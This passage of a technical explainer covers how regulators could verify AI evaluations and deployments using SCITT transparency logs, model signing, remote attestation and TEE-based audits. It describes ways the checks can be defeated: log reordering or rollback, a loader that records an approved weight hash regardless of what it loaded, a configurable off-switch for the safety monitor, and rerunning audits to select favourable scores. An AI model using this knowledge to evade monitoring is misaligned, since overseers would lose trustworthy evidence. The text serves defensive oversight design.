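The evaluator attaches the receipt to the statement and sends both to the regulator, along with the report. If the regulator already has the public keys of the evaluator and the log, it can check everything offline:

1. Hash the report and compare the result with the hash in the statement.
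2. Check the evaluator's signature on the statement.
3. Hash the signed statement and combine it with e, gh and abcd to get the log's top hash.
4. Check the log's signature on that top hash.

The receipt leaves out the top hash so that the checking software must compute it, according to Steele and colleagues. If the receipt supplied the top hash, a poorly written program might verify the log's signature on that hash without checking that the proof leads to the same hash.

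RFC 9943 also allows the reader to check only the receipt and rely on the service to have checked the issuer's signature. A regulator has little reason to do this, since checking one more signature takes almost no effort.

The regulator can't check the hash of the weights until it has a copy of them. Even so, the hash ties the evaluator's verdict to one exact set of weights, so neither the evaluator nor the provider can later claim that the verdict was about a different set.

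The log size and position can also reveal information. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that holds only breach notices, where each receipt shows how many breaches came before. A provider with a separate log for AI incidents would have the same problem, though its regulator might find the information useful.

### Limits of a receipt

A receipt shows that the evaluator made a claim, not that the claim is true. If the evaluator finds a mistake, it should register a new statement with the same issuer and subject. But the old receipt remains valid, so a regulator that checked the March statement offline would not learn that the evaluator withdrew it in June.

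Birkholz and colleagues warn that the order of the entries may differ from the order of signing unless the service's policy says otherwise. Suppose the evaluator signs a pass for a model on 3 March, then finds a serious flaw and signs a fail on 20 March. If the provider, which holds both statements, registers the fail before the pass, anyone who treats the last entry as the latest verdict will think the model passed.

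Signed dates would prevent this. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) requires a timestamp in the signed header whenever a statement's meaning depends on time. An issuer may supply the date itself, but it could then backdate the statement, so the document recommends a third-party timestamp where that matters.

RFC 9943 also allows a service whose receipt-signing key has been stolen to roll back its log to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. An honest operator may need to do this, but regulators should treat the provision with caution because an operator could falsely report a theft to remove awkward entries. Regulators should keep their own copies of statements and receipts, and require the operator to re-register everything it rolled back.

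Neither RFC requires witnesses. RFC 9943 requires everyone with access to a log to see the same sequence of entries, but leaves the method to the log's design. A regulator worried about split views would have to ask for witness signatures separately.

### SCRAPI and working implementations

RFC 9943 leaves communication between client and service to the Reference APIs document, known as SCRAPI, which defines web requests for registering a statement, collecting its receipt and fetching the service's public keys. A slow service may first return only the address where the receipt will appear. Registration can still fail after that, so the evaluator has to check later that the receipt exists.

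SCRAPI has no request for reading the log or listing every statement about a model, which is a serious gap for oversight. A regulator checking whether the evaluator withdrew its March result, or an auditor replaying the whole log, needs a separate arrangement with the operator. CT logs, by contrast, have a standard way to download entries.

The IETF has approved SCRAPI as a Proposed Standard, but when its status page was last updated, in August 2026, it was still waiting for its first edit by the RFC Editor. It remains an Internet-Draft until it is published as an RFC, so a rule could cite RFC 9942 and RFC 9943 but should not cite SCRAPI until then.

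The IETF's approval announcement for *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* names three implementations, from DataTrails, Tradeverifyd and Microsoft, and describes all of them as open source. The list is good evidence that people can build the design, but weaker evidence of demand for it, because Microsoft and Tradeverifyd employees helped write the RFCs.

Microsoft's implementation, Signing Transparency, is a public ledger of software-signing events that issues SCITT receipts. Microsoft introduced it as a preview and says it records programs, container images and firmware updates. Registering an evaluator's report would be a new use for it.

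The standards still have small errors and gaps. IETF working-group slides (2026) propose correcting five example figures in RFC 9943, because software rejects the samples when developers copy them. The mistake doesn't affect the format itself. RFC 9942 defines only one log structure, the Merkle tree from RFC 9162. In October 2026, the working group was discussing on an IETF mailing list whether to adopt a receipt profile for another structure.

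### What to put in a statement

SCITT leaves the payload's content and format to the issuer, so regulators will have trouble comparing results if every evaluator invents its own format. RFC 9943 suggests several existing formats for software, some of which also suit AI models.

The most general format is in-toto, which is used for claims about software. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has three main parts. The subject lists the artifacts and their hashes, the predicate type identifies the kind of claim, and the predicate holds the claim itself. In the evaluator's case, the subject would be the weights, and the predicate would hold the test result and the report's hash. Because in-toto matches subjects by hash alone, software can gather every claim about the same weights, even if the issuers name the model differently. The in-toto project calls its signed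 claims "attestations", but they need no special hardware.

ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, describes two kinds of record that can use this format. SLSA provenance (from Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) describes how someone built a model. An AI bill of materials lists what went into it, including training datasets, the foundation model it started from, and other dependencies. SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main formats for bills of materials.

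Such lists are most useful when something goes wrong. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), gives the example of a dataset that has to be withdrawn in the foundation's *Signing the Future* (2026). A tool called GUAC could use the provenance records to find every model in production that used the dataset. A regulator could run the same search for a dataset found to contain illegal images.

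Any answer based on a bill of materials depends on the list being accurate and complete. An individual draft submitted to the IETF criticizes two bill-of-materials formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, for recording a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. Signing and registering a bill of materials would help, but it wouldn't reveal a dataset that the provider left out.

Provenance can be stronger if an outside build platform generates it. The project page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes a related effort to generate SLSA provenance for models on GitHub Actions or Google Cloud. This helps less when a developer trains on machines it controls, because the developer would be generating its own provenance.

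### Sigstore and Rekor

Sigstore has far more users than SCITT. According to the Sigstore blog, the software repositories Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central adopted Sigstore-signed in-toto statements between May 2024 and January 2025.

Sigstore is attractive mainly because signers don't have to look after a long-term key. A developer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account and receives a short-lived certificate that ties the account to a temporary key. The developer signs with that key, and Sigstore's transparency log, Rekor, records the event. The signature, certificate and inclusion proof go into one file called a bundle, which users can check offline.

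An evaluator could register its results with Sigstore today. The regulator would have to know which account to expect, because anyone with an account can sign. A SCITT service can reject unaccredited evaluators at registration, whereas with Sigstore the regulator has to filter them out itself.

Sigstore has also released a second version of the log, Rekor v2, which stores its tree as static tiles, as newer CT logs do, and starts a new log each year. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* lists several features that the new version drops:

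- It doesn't timestamp entries, so signers need a separate timestamp service.
- It has no search index.
- It doesn't store the signed statements themselves, so somebody else has to keep them.
- It no longer has an entry type for COSE, the signing format that SCITT uses.

The last change means that an evaluator can't simply send the same signed statement to a SCITT service and to Rekor v2.

Sigstore planned to make Rekor v2 the default, but its *Rekor evolution* announces that the public service will stay on v1 "for the foreseeable future". The project wants to limit disruption, because moving to v2 would break some client software and the coming switch to quantum-resistant signatures will break clients again. Rekor v2 runs in production, and projects can opt in.

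Forgeries are easier to catch on Rekor v2 than on v1. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains why the company's AICR software project opted in to v2. The team wanted to watch the log for signatures made in the project's name that didn't come from a release, since these would point to a stolen identity. Rekor v1 couldn't search for that kind of identity, so the team would have had to read every entry, and its scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. Reading v2's tiles was roughly a hundred times faster, enough for a single worker to keep up. An evaluator looking for forged reports in its own name would face the same problem on v1.

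It is less clear how well Rekor v2 protects against split views. At launch, Sigstore promised that witnessing would come "soon", and NVIDIA now lists witnessing as a feature. A regulator should check that the checkpoints it receives carry witness signatures.

### Signing AI models

A large model usually consists of many files, which makes it harder to compute a single hash of the weights. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard way to handle this. The signer lists all the model's files with the hash of each, then signs the list. A user recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. The check fails even if someone has replaced only the tokenizer (the file that controls how the model splits text into pieces).

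Model signing protects against impostors and insiders. Maruseac says that users can't rely on a model's name, and gives the example of copies of Meta's Llama models that security researchers uploaded to Hugging Face. He also mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by tampering with saved checkpoints.

An OMS signature doesn't have to appear in any log. Signers can use Sigstore, which records the signature in its Rekor log, but they can also use a company certificate or a bare key. A regulator that wants a public record would have to require Sigstore or another log as well as OMS.

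NVIDIA's model catalogue, NGC, shows the difference between signing models and logging the signatures. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes there since March 2025. Users verify a model by downloading a certificate from NVIDIA and checking the signature against it, without consulting a log. They can be confident that the files are what NVIDIA signed. But if NVIDIA, or someone who had stolen its key, signed an altered model for one customer, that check would still pass and there might be no public trace. The catalogue is good evidence that signing models is practical at scale, but not that anyone logs the signatures.

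OMS is still changing, and the October 2025 release of its software is labeled "Alpha". Each signature file can hold only one claim, so an evaluation result needs its own file, as does a record that model B is a compressed version of model A. Maruseac told OpenSSF in July 2026 that version 2 should put all these claims in one file. One proposal puts each claim on its own line, but then somebody could delete a line, such as one recording a bad evaluation.

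OMS works best for models that people download, because they can hash the files before loading them. Someone who uses a model on the provider's servers never receives the files. The provider could publish its signed list of hashes, but the customer would have nothing to compare it with.

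## Remote attestation and its message formats

Customers of a hosted model cannot hash its files themselves, but remote attestation offers a partial substitute. Hardware in the server stores hashes of the software that the server loads and signs them so that an outsider can check them. In the regulator's case, this helps most directly with checking whether the safety monitor was running. To show which model is loaded, the server must also hash the weights.

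*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the usual vocabulary for remote attestation. The IETF published it as RFC 9334, an Informational document, so it gives engineers shared terms but no requirements that a machine could be tested against.

### One exchange from start to finish

RFC 9334 assigns roles, and one organisation can hold several of them. In the regulator's case they might look like this:

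- The attester is the provider's server, which produces evidence about itself.
- The verifier checks the evidence and issues a result.
- The relying party is the regulator, which acts on the result.
- The endorser is the chip's manufacturer, which vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence.
- The reference value provider is whoever supplies the measurements that approved software should produce.

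An exchange has five steps:

1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The server's hardware signs its measurements together with the nonce, and the server returns them as evidence.
3. The verifier checks the nonce and the signature. To know that the signing key belongs to genuine hardware, it relies on an endorsement, usually a certificate from the manufacturer.
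4. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values and applies its own policy, such as a minimum firmware version.
5. The verifier signs a result, and the regulator decides what to do about it.

The nonce prevents the server from replaying good evidence from last month. It doesn't show when the server took its measurements, which may have been at startup weeks earlier. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces evidence. A regulator who wants to know whether the monitor ran throughout November therefore needs repeated checks, at times the provider can't predict.

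RFC 9334 describes two alternatives to nonces. In the first, the hardware signs a timestamp, but many trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware-isolated areas that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter, have no trustworthy clock of their own. In the second, a central service regularly sends a new shared identifier to every machine and verifier, and each machine includes the latest one in its evidence. This could suit a provider with thousands of servers, because the verifier doesn't have to track a separate nonce for each.

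### Passports and background checks

Evidence and results can be passed between the parties in two ways. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier, as an employer might contact an applicant's former employers.

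The background-check model suits a regulator better than the passport model because the regulator decides when to ask, chooses the verifier and can keep the raw evidence. In the passport model, the provider decides when to renew its result and could show one that predates a change to its system. The regulator can limit this by accepting only recent results from verifiers it trusts, but it may never see the evidence behind them.

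Passports work better for customers because the provider can show the same result to thousands of them, and they only have to check the verifier's signature, without understanding each chip's format. Passports also keep the evidence away from strangers. Evidence can reveal which firmware a machine runs, and Birkholz and colleagues point out that this helps attackers target machines with known weaknesses.

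A provider can use both the background-check and passport models. The regulator could run a background check and return the signed result to the provider, which could then show it to customers. RFC 9334 includes this combination as an example. To stop one machine from presenting another's result, *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) requires the server's hardware to add its own signature over the verifier's.

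### How measurements accumulate

A server loads many programs as it starts, but its security hardware has only a few registers to hold measurements. The hardware therefore folds each new measurement into the register's current value:

```
new = H(old || measurement)
```

H is a hash function, and engineers call this operation "extending" the register. Suppose a server starts in three steps, and each program measures the next one before starting it:

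```
At power-on             R0 = 0
Firmware measures
the bootloader          R1 = H(R0 || hash of bootloader)
Bootloader measures
the kernel              R2 = H(R1 || hash of kernel)
Kernel measures
the safety monitor      R3 = H(R2 || hash of monitor)
```

The bootloader is a small program that starts the operating system, and the kernel is the operating system's core. If the provider installs an altered kernel, the bootloader extends the register with that kernel's hash before running it, so R2 and R3 no longer match the reference values. The altered kernel can extend the register again, but it can't reset the register to zero or find a measurement that produces the expected value. Loading the same programs in a different order would also change R3.

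The verifier can't tell from R3 alone which program changed, so the server also sends an event log that lists every measurement, and the verifier recalculates R3 from it. The event log doesn't need its own signature, because an edited log wouldn't produce the signed value of R3. An ordinary tamper-evident log uses the same kind of hash chain, but here the latest hash is stored in hardware that the server's software can't rewrite.

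Nothing measures the firmware that runs first, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's assurance about it. Birkholz and colleagues call such a component a root of trust. The registers also record only what the server loaded, so if the monitor crashes on 9 November, R3 keeps the same value until the next restart.

### Six hardware formats

Hardware makers package and sign evidence in different ways. These are the formats that an AI provider's servers are most likely to use:

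| Format | What the signature covers | Signing key | Root certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM 2.0 quote | A hash of selected registers, and the nonce | An attestation key inside the TPM | TPM manufacturer |
| DICE certificate | The next layer's public key and measurement | A key derived for the layer below | Device manufacturer |
| SPDM measurements | Hashes of a device's firmware and settings, and the nonce | The device's own key | Usually the device manufacturer |
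| AMD SEV-SNP report | A virtual machine's starting contents and settings, and 64 bytes it chooses | A key tied to the chip and its firmware version, or one that AMD issues to a cloud company | AMD |
| Intel TDX quote | A virtual machine's starting contents, four registers, and 64 bytes it chooses | A key in Intel's quoting enclave, which a processor-specific key certifies | Intel |
| NVIDIA GPU report | Hashes of GPU firmware and settings, and the nonce | The GPU's own key | NVIDIA |

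**TPM 2.0.** A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or firmware that does the same job, found in most PCs and servers. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, writes the specification, and ISO has published a version of it as ISO/IEC 11889. A TPM stores and signs measurements that other software supplies, so a quote (the signed measurements) is no more reliable than that software. A TPM also doesn't stop the server's operator from reading or changing memory.

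Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested quotes from a simulated TPM. One register held a stand-in for the model's hash, and the quote covered a nonce and the hash of a record of an AI agent's actions. A fresh quote from the approved setup passed. When Sokolov extended the model's register with a different value, the signature was still valid but the register no longer matched the approved value. An old quote failed the nonce check, and a genuine quote presented with a forged agent record also failed. The test is good evidence that the protocol works as intended, but Sokolov acknowledges that a simulated TPM can't show how well real hardware resists attack.

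The **Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE)**, another Trusted Computing Group design, suits chips too small or cheap for a TPM. The hardware combines a secret unique to the device with the hash of the first software it loads, and derives a key from the two. Each layer of software then does the same for the next layer and signs a certificate containing that layer's measurement. Altered firmware ends up with a different key, so reporting a false hash can't make it appear to be the approved version.

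The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry standards body DMTF, lets a server query its own components, such as network cards, drives and GPUs. The server sends a nonce, and the component returns its measurements with a signature over the exchange.

**AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX** are TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so the cloud company hosting it can't read it. In AI services, the 64 bytes that the virtual machine chooses usually hold a hash of the nonce and of a public key that the virtual machine has just created. A customer who connects using that key knows that the connection ends inside the attested machine, as long as the approved software keeps the private key there. Without this link, a provider could attest a server running the approved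 software and answer customers from a different one.

TDX and SEV-SNP differ in how they record software that loads after the virtual machine launches. TDX has four registers that the virtual machine can extend as it starts. SEV-SNP measures only the starting contents, so operators often add a virtual TPM to record the rest. Intel's processor can't sign a quote directly, so it produces a report that only the same machine can check. The quoting enclave, a small TEE that runs Intel's code, then turns the report into a quote that outsiders can verify.

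Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode and report their measurements in SPDM's format. NVIDIA publishes signed reference values for its firmware and driver. The GPU's report doesn't cover the program or model the GPU is running, so the verifier also needs evidence from the CPU. For a virtual machine with eight GPUs, the verifier may have to check nine reports from two manufacturers and confirm that they all belong to that virtual machine.

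In all six formats, the certificate chain normally ends at the hardware manufacturer, so a regulator has to trust that manufacturer even if it chooses its own verifier.

### The Entity Attestation Token

A verifier that supports all these formats needs separate code for each. The IETF's RATS working group has tried to define a common layer above them. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), published as RFC 9711, defines the group's main finished format. An EAT is a signed list of claims about a device, in JSON (a common text format) or CBOR. It can carry either evidence or a verifier's result.

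The token below adapts the simplest example in RFC 9711 to the provider's server. The notes on the right are not part of the token, and the signature that would surround it is left out:

```
{
  "eat_nonce": "MIDBNH28iioisjPy",   the verifier's nonce
  "ueid":      "AgAEizrK3Q",         this machine's permanent ID
  "oemid":     76543,                the hardware's manufacturer
  "dbgstat":   "disabled-since-boot",  debugging off since startup
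  "swname":    "Safety Monitor",     the software's name
  "swversion": ["3.0"]               the software's version
}
```

The debugging claim matters because debugging tools can let someone inspect or change a program's memory while it runs. The software's name is weak evidence because it is free text and the token contains no hash to support it. RFC 9711 has a separate "measurements" claim for hashes, which a regulator should require.

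A rule that required only "an EAT" would achieve very little. RFC 9711 (Lundblade et al.) sets no minimum level of security and notes that some implementations may rely on "simple software defenses". It also leaves the choice of claims to each application. A token containing only a nonce would comply with the document's one ready-made profile, which is for small devices.

A profile is a list of the claims, algorithms and other options that a particular use requires. Anyone can write one without registering it or taking it through the IETF. A regulator could therefore publish its own profile for AI servers, requiring a nonce, a debugging claim, and hashes of the monitor and the kernel.

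An EAT can also contain other EATs, which helps with the server with eight GPUs. If the GPU tokens were sent separately, an attacker could replace a bad one with a good one from another machine. Putting them inside the server's signed token binds them to that server's token.

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA hardware still produces evidence in vendor-specific formats, but Arm's confidential computing design uses EAT. NVIDIA's online verification service also returns its results as EATs. For most AI servers today, EAT is therefore more useful for results than for evidence.

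### Reference values and results

The rest of the common layer is unfinished:

| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 9334 | Roles and vocabulary | Informational RFC, January 2023 |
| RFC 9711 (EAT) | Tokens for evidence and results | Proposed Standard, April 2025 |
| CoRIM | Reference values and endorsements | Internet-Draft, version 12, in working-group last call in November 2026 |
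| AR4SI | Vocabulary for results | Internet-Draft, version 10, with an expiry date of 19 November 2026 |
| EAR | Message format for results | Internet-Draft, version 4, with an expiry date of 27 November 2026 |

CoRIM is the closest to completion. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a file in which a supplier lists the measurements a verifier should expect. A manifest can specify an exact hash, but it can also allow a range of values or a minimum security version, so that a routine update doesn't make every check fail. The design assumes that several suppliers each describe the part they know best. For the provider's server, AMD or Intel might describe the processor's firmware, NVIDIA the GPU's, and the provider its own monitor.

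The last of these is a problem for oversight because, if the provider supplies the reference value for its own monitor, a match shows only that the server loaded what the provider said it would load. An outside evaluator should confirm the value, and publishing it in a log would make it harder to change unnoticed.

AR4SI, a draft by Voit and colleagues, gives verifiers a small vocabulary for reporting attestation results, so that a relying party doesn't have to learn every chip's details. The verifier assigns one of four tiers to each aspect of the machine, such as its hardware, configuration or executable code. "Affirming" means that the verifier found the aspect trustworthy, "warning" that it has concerns, "contraindicated" that the machine is untrustworthy in that respect, and "none" that it makes no claim. The verifier gives its reason as a number, and the standard reasons are numbered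 2 to 31 for affirming, 32 to 95 for warning and 96 to 127 for contraindicated.

EAR puts those ratings into an EAT. In one example in *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026), a device scores 2 for its identity and hardware but 96 for executables, because the verifier found unauthorised code or configuration in memory. The overall status can't be better than the worst rating, so it is "contraindicated". The document is still a draft, and the text below the example lists a configuration warning that the token doesn't contain.

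EAR's most useful feature for an auditor is the context it records. Every result must identify the verifier's developer and software build. It can also include the original evidence and name the policies the verifier applied, so that someone else can repeat the check. Both are optional, so a regulator would have to ask for them.

Progress on AR4SI and EAR has been slow. The 2025 version of AR4SI by Voit, Birkholz and colleagues expired in February 2026, and the current one followed in May. EAR takes its ratings from AR4SI, so it can't easily be finished first.

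### Verifier software

Veraison is an open-source verifier from the Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation project. It takes evidence, reference values and endorsements, and produces attestation results. Fossati and colleagues list three Veraison libraries that implement EAR, and the CoRIM draft also names Veraison as an implementation. These implementations are evidence that the drafts are practical to implement, though some of the same people work on both the drafts and Veraison.

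Other open-source verifiers have narrower purposes. Keylime repeatedly checks TPM quotes from a fleet of servers, which is close to what a regulator would need for the safety monitor. Trustee, from the Confidential Containers project, checks TEEs before releasing secrets such as decryption keys to them. NVIDIA publishes code that checks its GPUs' reports locally.

A regulator could run any of these itself instead of relying on the provider's cloud company. The software is free, but someone must update its reference values as manufacturers release new firmware.

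### Why two verifiers can disagree

Even if the IETF finished every draft, what each chip measures would remain specific to its manufacturer. Lundblade and colleagues consider it impossible to standardise these measurements across platforms, and tell recipients to ask the measurement system's supplier what they mean. Signing keys, certificate chains and rules for judging old firmware also differ between manufacturers. One IETF draft describes how to convert DICE and SPDM evidence into CoRIM's format, but the verifier still has to determine whether to accept the converted measurements.

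That decision depends on the verifier's policy, which no standard controls. According to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, the RATS working group's charter puts policy formats out of scope. RFC 9711 sets no rules for verifiers either and leaves each relying party to find out how its verifier works.

Two verifiers can both follow the standards and report different results for the same evidence. For example, the evidence from the provider's server may have a valid signature and the correct hash for the monitor, but come from a processor whose firmware is one version old and has a published flaw. A verifier that accepts any genuine AMD firmware reports "affirming", while one that requires the latest version reports "warning". The first verifier might also report a different result for the same evidence next week, after AMD updates its reference values.

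Missing reference values can mislead a regulator more seriously. Fossati and colleagues give an example of a protected workload on an Arm machine. The verifier recognises the workload's identity but may lack reference values for its software, so it makes no claim about the executables and still gives the workload an overall status of "affirming". A regulator that read only the overall status could accept a server whose monitor nobody had checked.

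A regulator can avoid most of these surprises by specifying the policy and reference values itself, and by treating "none" as a failure for anything it cares about. It should also require the raw evidence with every result. If a second verifier then produces a different result, the regulator can trace the difference to a particular rule or reference value.

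## What attestation can show about an AI model

The evaluator's statement from March contains a hash, beginning 4be1, of the weights the evaluator tested. In December the regulator wants evidence that the provider's servers have loaded weights with the same hash. The usual hardware attestation formats have no field for model weights, so the provider has to include the hash in the evidence another way.

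### Getting the weights into evidence

One way to attest to a model is to include its weights in the image that the hardware measures at launch. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this for a public agency that uses AI to assess grant applications. Before the assessment starts, the processor measures the program that runs the model, the weights (or a reference to a sealed copy), the prompt template, the scoring rubric and the security settings.

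Including the weights in the launch image is awkward with large models. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) found that their trusted execution environment (TEE) could need several times as much memory as its launch image, so they sent the weights in after launch.

The alternative is to measure only the server program at launch and have that program hash the weights as it loads them. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, a separate work despite the similar title, suggests that the program could record the hash in the evidence's free field, in a register or in a log of measured files. The regulator's reasoning then has four steps:

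1. The manufacturer's certificate shows that genuine hardware signed the evidence.
2. The launch measurement matches the published server program.
3. Somebody has read the program's source code and confirmed that it hashes the weights it loads and records the result.
4. The recorded hash begins 4be1 and matches the evaluator's statement in full.

The hardware attests to which program was launched, but the hash of the model's weights comes from the program itself. A program could be written to record the approved hash whatever weights it loaded, and the hardware would still sign that record. The regulator could detect this only from the program's launch measurement, which would differ from that of the approved program.

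The reviewer should also check when the program computes the hash. If it hashes a file on disk and then reads the file again to load it, the machine's operator could swap the file in between. The program should hash the copy in protected memory and record a new hash if it loads different weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at startup and reuses that hash for every answer. For each answer, the system also signs a record linking the model, inputs, system prompt and output.

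If all four steps succeed, the regulator knows that this machine loaded the weights the evaluator tested, but not what the provider's other servers loaded. A customer can tell that an answer came from the attested machine only if the evidence covers either the answer itself or the key for the connection.

### Was the safety monitor running?

A hash of the monitor's code doesn't show that the monitor kept running. The provider can give stronger evidence by writing the server program so that it sends only answers the monitor has approved. If the monitor crashes, the service stops too. The regulator can then rely on the program's design instead of checking the server every few minutes, as long as a reviewer has confirmed that the code can't bypass the monitor.

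That review has to include the settings. If a configuration file can switch the monitor off, the evidence must cover that file. Many monitors are AI models, so the evidence must also cover their weights and the score at which they block an answer. If the monitor runs on a separate machine, the server has to verify that machine's evidence before sending it requests.

### Why identical weights can behave differently

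*FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a way to prove which computation produced an answer from a commercial AI service. It lists in detail what to hold fixed besides the weights, and the first five rows below come from that list. Filters and tools matter for the same reason.

| What to measure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number format | A server can compress the weights after hashing them, which changes the answers but not the hash |
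| Tokenizer and prompt layout | They determine what the model receives |
| System prompt and other added text | One new instruction can turn a refusal into an answer |
| Sampling settings | They control how randomly the model picks each piece of text |
| Stop rules | They can cut off a warning at the end of an answer |
| Filters and the safety monitor | They control which answers reach the customer |
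| Tools and search | They give the model new information and let it act |

A model's benchmark score can depend on sampling, compression and prompting. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model three times on a multiple-choice test, using different machines but the same prompts and settings. It scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%, and they attribute the differences to random sampling. An uncompressed version scored 58.9%, compared with the model's published score of 66.7%. They attribute the gap between those two scores to prompting, because the published test included five worked examples in each prompt.

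Everything in the *FlashProve-Next* configuration except the weights is small enough to disclose in full with every proof. A provider that wants to keep its system prompt secret could give the regulator a hash instead. Prompts often contain the date or the customer's name, so the provider should hash the template before filling it in.

Tools are harder to cover. For example, the evidence can show which web search service the server program is set to call, but not what that service will return.

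### Running an audit inside a TEE

Matching December's model to March's is useful only if the March evaluation was sound. Schnabl and colleagues designed their system for a provider and an auditor who don't trust each other. The provider won't hand over its weights, and the auditor won't hand over its test questions, because the provider could use them to cheat. Both may also have to rely on a cloud company's machines. The system runs the audit inside a TEE that neither side can look into, in three stages:

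1. **Preparation (optional).** The provider sends its encrypted model to a TEE, which compresses it and signs evidence linking the hashes of the full and compressed versions.
2. **Audit.** A fresh TEE creates an encryption key and proves with evidence that the key is its own. The provider uses the key to send the weights, and the auditor uses it to send the test code and data. The TEE runs the tests, releases one overall result, and signs evidence linking the result to the hashes of the model and the audit.
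3. **Use.** Another TEE fetches the audit's evidence and loads the model, but shuts down if the hash doesn't match. Each answer comes with evidence linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. A customer who gets a harmful answer can use this to show a regulator what the audit missed.

Anyone implementing the second stage should follow the paper's text rather than its pseudocode. In the pseudocode, the signature covers the hashes of the model and the audit but not the result, so someone could attach a better score to genuine evidence.

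The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic answers). Schnabl and colleagues compared it with three setups without a TEE:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score | Toxic answers |
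|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No TEE, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No TEE, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No TEE, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The trusted execution environment (TEE) slowed the model by only about 10% but doubled the cost, because it needed a larger machine. Using ordinary processors instead of a GPU raised the cost far more. At the paper's prices, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper reports a figure of 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for four cores without the TEE.

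Even so, a million tokens would cost only $58, but they would take more than six days, for a model far smaller than the ones regulators worry about most.

Schnabl and colleagues list several other limits. Everyone has to trust the hardware vendor, here Amazon. Running the audit on several vendors' TEEs would let each reader choose which vendor to trust, but a flaw in any one TEE could then leak the weights or the test questions. Customers might also extract parts of the model through their prompts. The researchers expected a GPU version to cut the overhead to as little as five times, but at the time the protection did not extend across multiple GPUs.

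That last limit no longer applies to newer hardware. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, its current server GPUs support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs. In NVIDIA's own tests of a 397-billion-parameter model, turning on the protection reduced throughput by 1% to 7.5%. Speed is therefore no longer a good reason to refuse an audit inside a TEE, at least for models that fit on one eight-GPU server.

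As Imamura points out, a TEE doesn't stop a developer from running many audits and disclosing only the favourable ones. When scores vary by four points from run to run, a developer could pass just by repeating the same test. A regulator should specify the test, the settings and the number of runs in advance.

### Attesting to properties and training steps

A regulator usually cares more about whether a program has some property, such as having no backdoor, than about the program's hash. Property attestation tries to prove the property without revealing the program. In Imamura's design, one TEE builds the secret source code into a program, and a second runs security checks on the same code. Both sign the source code's hash, so a verifier can link the running program to the results of the checks. The design could also cover a model's score on a safety benchmark, but Imamura's prototype only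 ran a security scanner on a Python script.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to more stages of a model's life, including data preparation, training, fine-tuning, compression, evaluation and use. For each operation, a TEE hashes the inputs and outputs and signs the hashes together with the operation's name. A verifier can chain these signed records together. For example, one record might show that model B came from fine-tuning model A on a particular dataset, and another that model B produced a particular answer.

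Training data poses a special problem because it is often too large for protected memory. It stays on an ordinary disk, where the machine's operator could change it after the TEE has hashed it. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record at the moment the training program reads it. Training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary hash chain would give a different result for every order, so they multiply the hashes instead:

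```
dataset hash = h(record 1 || 1) × h(record 2 || 2) × h(record 3 || 3) ...
```

The multiplication is modulo a large prime, which keeps the result at a fixed length, and the order of the factors doesn't matter. Each hash includes the record's position, so the operator can't supply record 7 when the program requests record 12.

The researchers tested this on an Intel TDX machine with one NVIDIA H100 GPU. These are the times for some of the operations, with datasets read from disk where the operation used one:

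| Operation | Without measurement | With measurement | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Compressing Llama-3.1-8B | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5.1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 12.6% |
| Chat sessions, 50 prompts in total | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 12.8% |
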